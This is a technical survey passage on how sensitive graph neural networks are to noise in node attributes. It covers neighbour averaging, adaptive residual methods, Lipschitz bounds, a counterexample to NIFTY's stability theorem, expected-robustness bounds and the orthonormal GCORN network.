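Averaging over neighbours barely shrinks patterns with a frequency near 2, where values alternate in sign from neighbour to neighbour, but it reverses their signs. Including each node in its own average lowers every frequency above zero, so fewer patterns have a frequency near 2.

NT and Maehara assume that the true attributes have low frequencies and contain enough information for the task, and that everything else is noise. Under these assumptions, they bound the error after k averaging steps by two terms. One is the distortion of the true attributes, which grows with k. The other is the remaining noise, which depends on the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after 2k steps. This probability accounts for the overlap. With two layers, it is 1/45 in the closed group of clients and about 1/1,000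 in the graph without shared neighbours. Their square roots are the 0.15 and 0.03 found above.

Their noise differs from the noise in an instability test unless all nodes have the same number of neighbours. They add the same amount of noise at every frequency, measured with more weight on well-connected nodes, so nodes with many neighbours receive less noise.

The first assumption held up fairly well on three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. NT and Maehara rebuilt the attributes from only the lowest frequencies and trained a perceptron on them, and accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of frequencies. They also added noise with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05. Two models that average twice before applying any learned weights tolerated it better than a GCN, which applies its first weights after one averaging step. However, the noise was present during training, unlike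 in an instability test, so the GCN's loss of accuracy may come from learning the noise.

*Generalization of Graph Neural Networks is Robust to Model Mismatch* (2024) makes a similar assumption and defends it as mild because some similarity among neighbours is expected. But a graph network does not have to be a low-pass filter. *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proposes one that can also preserve high frequencies. *ARC* (2024), a method for finding anomalous nodes, uses the difference between a node's vector and those of its neighbours, which acts as a high-pass filter. Subtracting the neighbours' average leaves as much noise as adding it, about 1.01s for 44 neighbours, but cancels any signal the node shares with its neighbours.

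### When neighbours have different labels

*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) studies how averaging affects two classes of nodes on a random graph. Each node belongs to either class with probability 1/2. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q otherwise. A node's attributes follow a normal distribution around the mean of its class.

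In this model, averaging shrinks the distance between the class means by the factor (p − q)/(p + q), but it also divides the variance within each class by roughly the expected number of neighbours, D. Baranwal and colleagues prove that averaging lets a linear classifier separate classes whose means are about √D times closer together than it could otherwise. The proof requires that the graph is not too sparse, that p and q differ by a substantial proportion, and that the number of nodes is large relative to the number of attributes, though not exponentially large.

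The random variation in this theorem is the natural spread of attributes within a class, but the arithmetic carries over to added noise. Suppose the classes have the values +1 and −1, the dividing line is at 0, each node has 44 neighbours, and s = 0.5. Without the graph, a node exactly at its class value flips with probability 2.3%. The results after averaging over neighbours depend on who those neighbours are:

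| Neighbours of the same class | Neighbours of the other class | Node's value, if its class is +1 | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 11 | 0.50 | practically 0 |
| 23 | 21 | 0.05 | 27% |
| 11 | 33 | −0.50 | practically 0 |

Averaging is harmful in the middle case, where the edges carry almost no information about class, because it cancels most of the noise but even more of the signal. In the last row, most neighbours belong to the other class, so averaging makes the two classes swap sides. A classifier trained on such data learns the reversed rule and loses no accuracy. Wu and colleagues also note that their analysis does not require p to be larger than q.

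Neighbours of the other class reverse the sign of the average. This causes trouble when a node has few neighbours and the average includes the node itself, because the node's own value partly cancels theirs. A node of class +1 with two neighbours of the other class gets (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33, whereas it would get 1 if both neighbours belonged to its own class. Using separate weights for the node and its neighbours avoids this cancellation.

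Further layers reduce both the noise and the distance between the class means, but at different rates. If three in four of a node's neighbours share its class, the distance falls to 50%, 25% and 12.5% of its original size after one, two and three layers. Wu and colleagues show that the noise stops falling once a node has received information from nearly all the others. On sufficiently dense random graphs, this takes a number of layers that grows extremely slowly with the size of the graph. Adding layers can therefore make predictions more sensitive to noise, even though the noise does not grow.

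### Networks that treat abnormal attributes separately

A residual connection adds a node's starting vector back in at every step, so repeated averaging does not erase it. APPNP is a network that applies a perceptron first and then averages repeatedly. Each new vector is α times the node's starting vector plus (1 − α) times the average, so at least a fraction α of the node's own noise remains after any number of steps.

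In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (2021), Liu, Ding and colleagues tested the effect of badly wrong attributes by replacing those of some nodes with random values from a normal distribution. Residual connections improved accuracy on the unaltered nodes but reduced it on the altered ones.

Their remedy, AirGNN, sets the residual separately for each node. It compares the node's starting vector with the average over its neighbourhood, and calculates a weight

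β = max(1 − t/distance, 0)

where t is a threshold fixed by the settings. The new vector is β times the average plus 1 − β times the starting vector. A node whose distance is 10t takes 90% of its new vector from the average, and a node whose distance is t or less keeps its starting vector unchanged.

The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* reports these accuracies on Cora, with the attributes of 5% or 30% of nodes replaced:

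| | Replaced nodes, at 5% | Normal nodes, at 5% | Replaced nodes, at 30% | Normal nodes, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP with residual | 16.7% | 77.3% | 17.8% | 53.0% |
| APPNP without residual | 46.9% | 76.1% | 35.4% | 49.7% |
| AirGNN | 47.4% | 79.1% | 33.7% | 52.7% |

On the replaced nodes, AirGNN does no better than leaving out the residual. Its advantage is on the normal nodes, and at 30% even there it no longer outperforms APPNP with a residual. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) reported comparable or better results by adjusting the graph data at test time.

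These experiments are weak evidence about small noise on every node. The formula for β implies that if a node with a small error still resembles its neighbours, the distance stays below the threshold and AirGNN passes on all of the error. In practice the effect may be modest, since with 10% of nodes replaced, the normal nodes kept on average only 7.6% of their starting vector on Cora and 19.3% on CiteSeer. Liu and colleagues leave open how AirGNN performs when neighbours tend to differ.

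### Noise that also changes edges and labels

The calculations so far hold the edges fixed, but attribute noise can also change the edges. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* gives the example of a social network user whose fake profile attracts followers who would otherwise have no link to the user. A system that assigns people to communities from their profiles and links then mislabels some people.

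Averaging over neighbours removes less noise when the edges depend on the noisy attributes. If a table overstates a client's income and a bank builds the graph by linking similar rows, the client's neighbours will be people with higher incomes. Averaging their incomes then reinforces the error instead of correcting it. This applies to the NIFTY graphs, since any mistakes already in the tables affected which nodes were connected.

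The paper proposes DA-GNN, which models how noise spreads from attributes to edges and labels and estimates the clean edges and labels behind the observed ones. With 50% noise on Cora, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 69.7%, while AirGNN's fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. AirGNN is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it assumes the edges are correct. ProGNN, the strongest of the other methods, reached 66.4%.

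A further experiment removed parts of DA-GNN's noise model one after another. Without the influence of attributes and edges on labels, accuracy at the 50% noise level was 68.7%. Also removing the influence of attributes on edges lowered it to 56.1%, so most of the gain on Cora came from modelling the false edges. As in NT and Maehara's noise test, the noise was present in training, and here it affected the labels too. The losses therefore include the effect of learning from wrong examples and cannot be converted into instability scores.

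### Which architectures should be more sensitive

The following predictions come from the arithmetic, not from measurements, and assume that the learned weights are of similar size. On graphs with dozens of neighbours per node, GraphSAGE should be more sensitive to independent noise than a GCN, because the node's own noise reaches the classifier almost undiminished. GIN's sensitivity is harder to predict, because its noise relative to the signal can be as low as a GCN's, but only if neighbours have similar attributes and training scales the weights down to match the large sums.

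In networks that average over neighbours, the amount of noise that remains should depend strongly on the number of neighbours. On Credit defaulter, averaging would reduce the noise to 0.10s with 96 neighbours, as in the original edge file, and to 0.28s with 13, as in the smaller version. Within a graph, predictions should flip more often for poorly connected nodes than for well-connected ones at the same distance from the dividing line.

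Training could make any of these predictions wrong, for instance if GraphSAGE learned a small weight for the node's own attributes. Adding noise to the target node alone would test them directly. If that node has 44 neighbours, GraphSAGE's output should flip nearly as often as when every node receives noise, and a GCN's output should hardly flip at all.

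## Lipschitz bounds on how far a representation can move

The noise levels calculated so far are typical values for errors that are independent across nodes. A Lipschitz bound is stricter because it limits how far the output can move under any change to the attributes, including an error that all of a client's neighbours share. Agarwal and colleagues use such a bound to support their claim that NIFTY's representations are stable, but their proof omits the noise that reaches a node from its neighbours.

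### Definition and composition

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. For multiplication by a matrix, this is the spectral norm. For ReLU it is 1, and for the sigmoid it is 1/4, the slope at the sigmoid's steepest point. A rule that turns a probability into a label has no finite constant, because its output jumps at the dividing line, so the bounds below apply to representations and not to labels.

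When functions are applied one after another, their combined Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their individual constants. If the input of a two-layer network moves by a distance r, the output of the first layer, with constant L₁, moves by at most L₁ × r, and the output of the second, with constant L₂, moves by at most L₂ × L₁ × r. Three layers with a constant of 2 each therefore have a combined constant of at most 8, and three layers with a constant of 0.5 each have one of at most 0.125.

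The product of spectral norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next matrix halves the first entry and doubles the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, use the term "Lipschitz certificate" for an upper bound computable from the weights. Their standard example is the product of spectral norms for an ordinary feedforward network. Calculating the true constant may be intractable, so proofs and training methods generally use a certificate.

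### Noise on every node of a GCN

In a graph network, the output at one node depends on the attributes of many others, so the natural input is the whole attribute table X, with one row per node. The Frobenius norm measures the size of a change to this table. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all entries, which is the Euclidean norm of the change written out as one long vector.

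A GCN layer computes σ(ÂXW). The matrix Â contains the GCN weights from the previous section. If N is the table of noise, then

‖σ(Â(X + N)W) − σ(ÂXW)‖ ≤ ‖ÂNW‖ ≤ ‖Â‖ × ‖W‖ × ‖N‖

The first step holds because ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The second holds because Â stretches each column of N by at most a factor of Â's spectral norm, and W stretches each row by at most a factor of W's spectral norm.

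The spectral norm of Â is 1. Because Â is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it rescales certain patterns of values without otherwise changing them. Â has the same eigenvalues as the matrix that replaces each node's value with the average over the node and its neighbours. Averaging cannot produce a number larger in absolute value than the largest one it started with, so no eigenvalue can exceed 1 in absolute value. If all nodes have the same value, averaging changes nothing, so 1 is an eigenvalue.

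The graph therefore drops out of the bound. For K layers with weight matrices W_1, …, W_K,

‖change in the representations‖ ≤ ‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_K‖ × ‖N‖

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* also derives a Lipschitz constant for a GCN of any depth when only the attributes change. Edge changes need a separate proof there because they alter Â instead of the attributes.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of norm. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) uses the same short derivation but measures the graph matrix and the weights by their Frobenius norms as well. If every client in German credit had 44 neighbours, the Frobenius norm of Â would be √(1000/45), or 4.7, instead of 1. For 30,000 card holders with 96 neighbours each, it would be 17.6. This version of the constant grows with the number of nodes even though the layer becomes no more sensitive.

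The whole-graph bound limits the combined movement of all nodes. Dividing both sides by the square root of the number of nodes gives a bound on the root-mean-square movement. With 27 attributes, s = 0.1 and weight matrices of norm 1, the root-mean-square noise per node is about 0.52, so the root-mean-square movement of the representations is also at most about 0.52. Individual nodes can move further, but no more than 4% of them can move more than five times this distance, because otherwise their squared movements alone would exceed the total that the bound allows.

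Movement can be uneven when a well-connected node has poorly connected neighbours. Suppose a node has 50 neighbours, none of which has any other neighbour, and each of the 50 shifts by ε. The GCN weight on each is 1/√(51 × 2), or 0.099, so the central node moves by 4.95ε, although no attribute moved by more than ε.

The bound usually overestimates how far independent noise moves a representation, because averaging cancels most of that noise. On a graph where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, noise reaches the bound only if it shifts every node's attributes by the same amount.

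### Summed and averaged neighbours

The update that Agarwal and colleagues write down has separate weights for a node and for the sum over its neighbours. In table form, a layer computes σ(XW_a + AXW_n), where A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every pair of connected nodes and 0 elsewhere. The noise now reaches the output along two routes. The combined movement cannot be longer than the two separate movements added together, so the layer's constant is at most

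‖W_a‖ + ‖A‖ × ‖W_n‖

The norm of A is at most the largest number of neighbours any node has, and it equals that number when all nodes have equally many. It is at least the root-mean-square number of neighbours, because shifting every node by the same amount moves each node's neighbour sum by that amount times its number of neighbours. The mean and spread of the neighbour counts in the NIFTY paper put this lower bound at about 52 for German credit, 58 for Recidivism and 129 for Credit defaulter. With ‖W_a‖ = ‖W_n‖ = 1, the constant for one summing layer on German credit is therefore at least 53, and the product for two layers is at least 2,800. A GCN with weight matrices of norm 1 has a product of 1 at any depth.

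If the layer averages over neighbours, the whole-graph norm is a poor measure. Take the central node with 50 neighbours again and shift only that node, by 1. Each neighbour has no one else to average over, so its average also moves by 1, and the total change grows from 1 to √50, or 7.1. No single node has moved further than the original shift, however, which suggests measuring the noise by the largest change at any node. An average of several changes can never be longer than the longest of them, so

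largest change after the layer ≤ (‖W_a‖ + ‖W_n‖) × largest change before it

and for K layers one multiplies the K factors. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) follows the largest change at any node through a GCN in a similar way, although there the perturbation is in the weights and the attributes stay fixed.

This bound applies to PageRank, the method for ranking web pages by their links. Wittig and colleagues write a version of it as a network that averages over neighbours. Each layer sets a node's value to 1 − ξ plus ξ times the average of its neighbours' values, where ξ lies between 0 and 1. A node's own previous value has no weight, so the factor per layer is ξ. With ξ = 0.85, ten layers reduce any change in the starting values to at most 20% of its size, however many nodes the graph has.

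The averaging bound holds for each node individually, but it depends on the node with the largest noise. With s = 0.1 and 27 attributes, the noise on a typical client has length 0.52, while the largest among 1,000 clients is around 0.75.

| Layer | Measure of change | Largest factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | all nodes together | ‖W‖ |
| Sum of neighbours | all nodes together | ‖W_a‖ + ‖A‖ × ‖W_n‖ |
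| Average of neighbours | largest change at any node | ‖W_a‖ + ‖W_n‖ |

In the two layers with separate weights, the factor includes W_n, since noise on the neighbours has to pass through that matrix.

### NIFTY's Theorem 1, line by line

Agarwal and colleagues define stability for one node at a time. They describe node u by a vector b_u, which joins u's attributes to a list of zeros and ones recording which other nodes u is connected to. An encoder is stable in their sense if

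‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ L × ‖b̃_u − b_u‖

where ũ is node u after a change to its attributes, its edges or both. The vector b_u records who the neighbours are but contains none of their attributes. If a neighbour's income changes, b_u stays the same and the right-hand side is zero, even though the representation of u can move. The definition therefore works only for changes at u itself.

Theorem 1 claims that NIFTY's representations satisfy

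‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ ‖W_a^1‖ × … × ‖W_a^K‖ × ‖b̃_u − b_u‖

where W_a^k is the matrix that layer k applies to the node's own vector. The neighbour matrices W_n^k do not appear.

The proof begins by writing out layer k for the changed node:

h̃_u^k = σ(W_a^k h̃_u^(k−1) + W_n^k Σ h_v^(k−1))

The sum runs over u's neighbours after the change. A tilde marks u's own vector as changed, but the neighbours' vectors h_v have no tilde, so this first line already assumes that every neighbour has the same representation as on the clean graph.

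Next, the proof subtracts the clean version of the layer and removes σ. Removing σ requires its Lipschitz constant to be at most 1, as it is for ReLU, but the theorem assumes only that σ is Lipschitz continuous. An activation function with a constant of 2 would multiply the bound by 2 for every layer.

The two remaining terms are W_a^k times the change in u's own vector and W_n^k times the change in the sum of its neighbours' vectors. Each neighbour's vector is the same before and after the change, so the sum differs only if u has lost or gained an edge. Agarwal and colleagues drop this second term, arguing that it will be close to zero because the probability of removing an edge is very small (0.001 in their experiments).

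At that rate, a client in German credit with 44 neighbours loses at least one edge about 4% of the time, and a card holder with 96 neighbours about 9% of the time. The dropped term is zero for most nodes and small on average, but for the remaining nodes it contains a neighbour's entire vector. Suppose u has the value 1, its only neighbour has the value 10, and both weights are 1. Removing the edge changes one entry of b_u from 1 to 0, so the theorem's bound on the change in output is 1, but the output falls from 11 to 1. An estimate of average behaviour can omit the term because it is usually zero, but a bound meant to hold for every perturbation must include it.

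A correct bound for edge changes must depend on the size of the attributes. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) proves such a bound for networks in which the attributes stay fixed and only the matrices that spread them over the graph change. The bound increases with the network's depth and with the norms of the attribute table, the weights and the graph matrices.

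Once the neighbour term is gone, NIFTY's proof uses the definition of a matrix norm to bound the change in u's vector at layer k by ‖W_a^k‖ times the change in its previous vector. It then applies the composition rule to multiply these factors over the K layers.

### A counterexample

In a one-layer network that sums over neighbours, with W_a = W_n = 1, the output of node u moves by dε if the value of each of its d neighbours shifts by ε while u and all its edges stay the same. But the theorem's bound on this movement is zero, because b_u has not changed.

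If a client and all 44 neighbours have the value 1, the output is 45. If each neighbour's value then rises by 0.01, the output becomes 45.44. ReLU leaves these numbers unchanged because they are all positive.

The weights in this example also satisfy NIFTY's rule, which divides W_a by its spectral norm and leaves W_n unchanged. The rule allows W_n = 10 too, and the output would then move by 4.4. The theorem still fails if an average replaces the sum, because the output then moves by ε, which is more than zero.

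Node u moves by dε only if all its neighbours shift in the same direction. Independent noise would partly cancel, so u would move less, but the theorem leaves out this smaller movement too.

For one layer with fixed edges, the repair is to keep the second term:

‖change in h_u‖ ≤ ‖W_a‖ × ‖noise on u‖ + ‖W_n‖ × Σ ‖noise on v‖

where the sum runs over u's neighbours. In the example, the right-hand side is exactly dε, so no smaller limit would hold in general.

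### What the theorem does establish

The theorem holds for a one-layer encoder if only node u's attributes change, as when a single record is mistyped, and its neighbours and edges stay fixed. Then u's representation moves by at most ‖W_a‖ times the size of the noise on u. NIFTY's normalisation sets ‖W_a‖ to 1, so the representation moves no further than the attributes do.

With two or more layers, noise on u alone is enough to break the bound, because the noise passes to the neighbours in the first layer and returns to u in the second. Suppose again that all weights are 1 and the layers sum over neighbours. If u's attribute shifts by ε, the first layer moves u and each of its d neighbours by ε. In the second layer, u adds its own change to those of its neighbours and moves by (1 + d)ε. With 44 neighbours this is 45ε, while the theorem's bound is ε. The NIFTY experiments used a single layer,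 so they avoided this problem.

Agarwal and colleagues do not specify which nodes receive noise when they compute the instability score. If all nodes do, as is usual, the theorem does not cover the test, because a node's neighbours are noisy too. The theorem does not describe NIFTY's training either. During training, NIFTY compares the original graph with an altered one that contains a perturbed counterpart of every node, so a node's neighbours change along with it.

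The omitted part can account for most of the movement in a GCN, where a node with 44 neighbours has only a small weight in its own average. The theorem covers more of what a GraphSAGE layer does, because the layer applies a separate weight to the node's own vector.

Theorem 2, the paper's bound on counterfactual unfairness, has the same limitation because its proof follows the same steps. The bound covers a change in one client's recorded gender while the neighbours keep theirs. If every client's gender is flipped at once, the bound again omits the neighbours' contribution.

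Because of this gap, we cannot credit a low instability score under noise on every node to Theorem 1. NIFTY may still make predictions more stable, but that is a question for experiments.

### Bounds for attributes and edges together

Several recent results allow both attributes and edges to change and keep the neighbours in the calculation. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, study a regulator who decides how to distribute capital among banks that owe each other money. The nodes are banks, the attributes include their assets and debts to outsiders, and each edge has a weight equal to the amount owed. A message-passing network reads this graph, and Detering and colleagues prove that its output obeys

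‖change in output‖ ≤ q^K × ‖change in attributes‖ + α × (1 + q + … + q^(K−1)) × ‖change in edge weights‖

Here q is the product of the activation function's steepest slope, the largest norm among the weight matrices, and an upper limit on how much the aggregation step can stretch its input. Noise in the attributes enters at the input and passes through all K layers, each of which multiplies it by at most q, so the bound contains q^K. A change in the edges disturbs every layer, and each disturbance passes through only the layers after it, so the bound contains a sum of powers of q.

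The factor α includes a bound on the size of the values at each node, for the same reason that removing an edge was a problem for NIFTY's proof. The factor also grows with the square root of the number of nodes.

If the edges stay fixed, as in the usual instability test, only the first term remains. It has the same form as the whole-graph bounds above, with an added factor for the aggregation step. Each layer in this network takes as input a node's own vector, an aggregate over incoming edges and another over outgoing edges. On a graph where every edge runs both ways with weight 1 and every node has 44 neighbours, the formulas of Detering and colleagues give an aggregation factor of 62 for sums and 1.7 for averages. If the number of neighbours ranged from 9 to 100, the upper limits would be 141 and 4.8. The limit for averages depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest numbers of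 neighbours, so averaging has the greatest advantage on graphs where all nodes have similar numbers of neighbours.

If every node in the counterexample has 44 neighbours, a layer with weight 1 on the node, 1 on the incoming sum and 0 on the outgoing sum gives a bound of about 580ε, while u moves by at most 44ε. The bound is valid but very loose, partly because it covers the movement of all nodes at once.

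The theorem by Detering and colleagues requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, and bounded attributes and weights. For averages over neighbours, the set of edges must also stay the same and only their weights may change, because a new edge, even with a tiny weight, raises the number of neighbours by one and changes the average abruptly.

A similar jump occurs when Detering and colleagues extend the bound from the encoder to the probabilities of the regulator's decisions. The regulator may support only solvent banks, so a rounding error that moves a bank's net worth from just above zero to just below it removes the bank from the list of permitted recipients. The extended bound therefore holds only while this list does not change. Averages have smaller constants than sums, but they did not consistently perform better in the experiments. Detering and colleagues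 suggest this may be because averages can distinguish fewer graphs.

Wittig and colleagues show that networks with normalised sums, averages, or maxima and minima have one finite Lipschitz constant across graphs of every size, given a suitable distance between nodes in different graphs. They also require that finitely many balls of any chosen radius cover all possible inputs, because they aim to learn an algorithm from a finite training set.

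Plain sums fail this combined requirement. If every node has the value 1, a layer that sums over neighbours outputs the number of neighbours. In a complete graph, where every node is connected to every other, this number grows without limit as the graph does. Nodes from complete graphs of different sizes have outputs that differ by at least 1, so with a Lipschitz constant of L they must be at least 1/L apart. No finite number of balls with a radius below 1/L can cover them all. This problem does not arise on a single graph such as German credit, where the number of neighbours is fixed and a summing layer has a finite, though large, constant.

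Rauchwerger and Levie (2026), in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, prove Lipschitz continuity for networks that divide each sum by the total number of nodes in the graph. In the counterexample, u would then move by 44ε/1,000 on a graph of 1,000 clients. On graphs with relatively few edges, this division also shrinks the useful information that neighbours share. With 96 neighbours among 30,000 card holders, both that information and a shift common to all neighbours shrink by 99.7%, unless the weights grow to compensate.

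Their theorem measures changes in attributes and edges with a single number, the cut distance. The edge part is the largest change in total edge weight between any two groups of nodes, divided by the square of the number of nodes. Two random graphs with the same density can therefore be close even if they share few individual edges. The attribute part is the largest change in the sum of attribute values over any group of nodes, divided by the number of nodes. Independent noise does not cancel in this part, because the group can consist of only the nodes whose noise is positive.

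This distance is a poor measure of how far an individual client's representation moves. If one representation among 1,000 moves by 1 while the others stay fixed, the change counts as only about 0.001. The cut distance also allows the nodes to be rearranged before the comparison, so two clients could swap representations, and both their labels might flip, without changing the distance. An earlier theorem by Levie, which this one extends, keeps the nodes in a fixed order. Rauchwerger and Levie show that their constant grows at most polynomially with the size of the attributes and the Lipschitz constants of the network's parts, for a fixed number of layers.

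## Smoothness conditions other than a global Lipschitz constant

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every possible input, including attribute values that no client could have. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula that makes this explicit. For a Lipschitz function f, the smallest valid constant is

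L = supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x

Here J(x) is the Jacobian of f at x, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j, and ‖J(x)‖ is its spectral norm. The global Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs, so a single steep region sets it, however rare that region is in the data. The product of spectral norms, which is usually used in place of this constant, can be even larger.

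The sigmoid, for example, has a slope of 1/4 at a score of 0, where the predicted probability is 0.5, but only 0.018 at a score of 4, where the probability is 0.98. Its global Lipschitz constant of 1/4 overstates sensitivity to small noise at a score of 4 by a factor of 14.

### Local Lipschitz constants

A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs within a chosen distance r of the actual input x:

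L(x, r) = supremum of ‖J(z)‖ over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r

Noise of length at most r moves the output by at most L(x, r) times its length, because the straight line from the clean input to the noisy one stays inside this region. For the client with a score of 4, suppose that the noise can shift the score by at most 1. Between scores of 3 and 5, the sigmoid is steepest at 3, where its slope is 0.045, less than a fifth of the global constant.

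The slope at x alone does not bound how much noise of a given size can change the output. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 10 × ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 at x = 0.9, but noise of 0.2 moves the input past the bend at 1, and the output rises from 0.9 to 2.1, six times as far as the input moved. A guarantee needs the supremum of the slope over the whole region, which is again hard to compute. Sampling points in the region can miss the steepest one and underestimate the supremum.

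The region also has to be large enough to contain the noise. In a one-layer GCN, a client with 44 neighbours has 45 × 27 = 1,215 input attributes, and noise with s = 0.1 on all of them has a typical length of 3.5. Normal noise has no maximum length, so the guarantee holds only when the draw stays within r.

For small random noise, the Jacobian at x is still a good estimate of typical movement. If every entry of the input receives independent noise with standard deviation s, then

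average squared movement ≈ s² × (sum of the squared entries of J(x))

This estimate includes the neighbours' noise, which NIFTY's theorem omits, and accounts for how successive layers interact. In the earlier example of two matrices that undo each other, the product of their spectral norms is 4, but the Jacobian is the product of the matrices themselves, which has a norm of 1. Standard software computes Jacobians automatically, but each client needs a separate one.

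### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, bound a probability instead of the largest possible movement. For noise in the attributes, they define a network's vulnerability as

V = P(‖f(X + N) − f(X)‖ > τ)

where τ is the largest acceptable movement of the output. The noise table N is a uniform random draw from all tables in which no node's noise is longer than a budget ε, and the graph itself is a draw from the data distribution. The network has expected robustness at level γ if V ≤ γ.

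The definition allows different measures of how much the output changes. If the measure is the percentage of labels that flip and τ is 5%, V is the probability that a random draw flips more than 5% of the labels. The instability score averages over draws, so it can be low even when a few draws cause many flips. But the theorems below apply to continuous outputs, not to label counts.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also state that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness at the same level. This is wrong if an attacker chooses the noise, because V can be close to 0 even when damaging noise exists.

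The bound on V starts from a Lipschitz bound and uses Markov's inequality, which holds for any random quantity M that is never negative:

P(M > τ) ≤ (average of M) / τ

The reason is that every case with M above τ adds more than τ to the total. If M is the movement of the output and a Lipschitz bound limits it to C × ε, its average is at most C × ε too, so V ≤ C × ε/τ. For a GCN with K layers, when the largest change at any node measures the movement, this gives

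γ = ‖W_1‖_∞ × … × ‖W_K‖_∞ × ŵ × ε/τ

The norm ‖W‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. The weight of a walk along the graph's edges is the product of the GCN weights on its steps, and ŵ is the largest total weight of the walks from any one node. The theorem uses walks of K − 1 steps, but K layers pass information along K steps. In the earlier example of a node with 50 otherwise unconnected neighbours, one layer changes the central node's value by almost 5ε, while walks of zero steps would allow a change of only ε.

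Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that denser graphs are more vulnerable because they contain more walks, but the GCN weights largely cancel this effect. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, ŵ is 1 regardless of what that number is. ŵ rises when the number of neighbours is uneven across nodes. Under independent random noise, extra neighbours usually improve robustness.

A more serious weakness is that the Markov step adds nothing here. If C × ε is below τ, the Lipschitz bound already rules out a movement larger than τ, so V is 0. If C × ε is τ or more, the upper bound γ is at least 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

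Markov's inequality is more useful when applied to the average movement instead of the largest. Suppose every node has one attribute and 44 neighbours, the noise on each node is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and τ is 0.05. For a single GCN layer with weight 1, the theorem gives γ = 2, which is not a useful bound. The average squared movement of a node is (0.1²/3)/45, or 0.000074. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared movement with threshold 0.05², then shows that the node moves by τ or more with probability at most 3%.

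The bound for a GIN has a different fault. With B as a limit on the size of the attributes and Δ as the largest number of neighbours, it is

γ = ‖W_1‖_∞ × … × ‖W_K‖_∞ × (B × K × Δ + ε)/τ

This bound stays positive when ε is zero, even though the output cannot change if the input doesn't. The proof bounds the change in each neighbour's vector by the size of the whole vector. Tracking the actual change through the sum avoids this problem and shows that each layer multiplies the largest change at any node by at most (1 + Δ) × ‖W‖. With one layer, weight 1, 44 neighbours, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.45, while the published proof gives a bound of 44.01.

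### Orthonormal weights and GCORN

Since the GCN bound grows with the norms of the weight matrices, Abbahaddou and colleagues propose a GCN that keeps those norms small. Their Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN) replaces each weight matrix with a nearby orthonormal one, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The simplest version of the procedure repeats the step

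W ← W × (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

where I is the identity matrix. The step changes each singular value v of W, meaning each of its basic stretching factors, to v(3 − v²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The procedure converges if the starting matrix is not too far from orthonormal, which GCORN can ensure by first rescaling W according to its spectral norm. The steps are differentiable, so they run inside every forward pass of training. Their cost depends on the width of the layers and not on the size of the graph.

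Dividing W by its spectral norm would limit the largest stretching factor to 1. Orthonormalisation also raises the small factors to 1, so a square matrix preserves every distance instead of shrinking some directions. This does not improve the Lipschitz bound, but it prevents the network from gaining stability by discarding information in its weight matrices. The theorem uses ‖W‖_∞, which can be as large as 4 for a 16 × 16 orthonormal matrix, so the spectral-norm bound from the previous section is a better justification for GCORN.

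Abbahaddou and colleagues tested two-layer networks on four citation graphs and one graph of co-authors (CS), adding normal noise to the attributes. One of the competing methods was Parseval regularisation, which encourages orthonormal weights by another route. The table gives accuracy under noise, averaged over ten runs:

| Graph | GCN, s = 0.5 | Parseval, s = 0.5 | GCORN, s = 0.5 | GCN, s = 1 | Parseval, s = 1 | GCORN, s = 1 |
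|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.4% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 41.7% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| CiteSeer | 57.8% | 65.1% | 67.8% | 38.2% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| PubMed | 68.3% | 71.8% | 73.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 65.8% |
| CS | 85.3% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 68.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.3% |

GCORN was the most accurate in every row, although its lead on OGBN-Arxiv was smaller than the spread between runs. It also did best on all five graphs against a gradient-based attack on the attributes. The same idea raised a GIN's accuracy on Cora at s = 1 from 54.5% to 66.7%.

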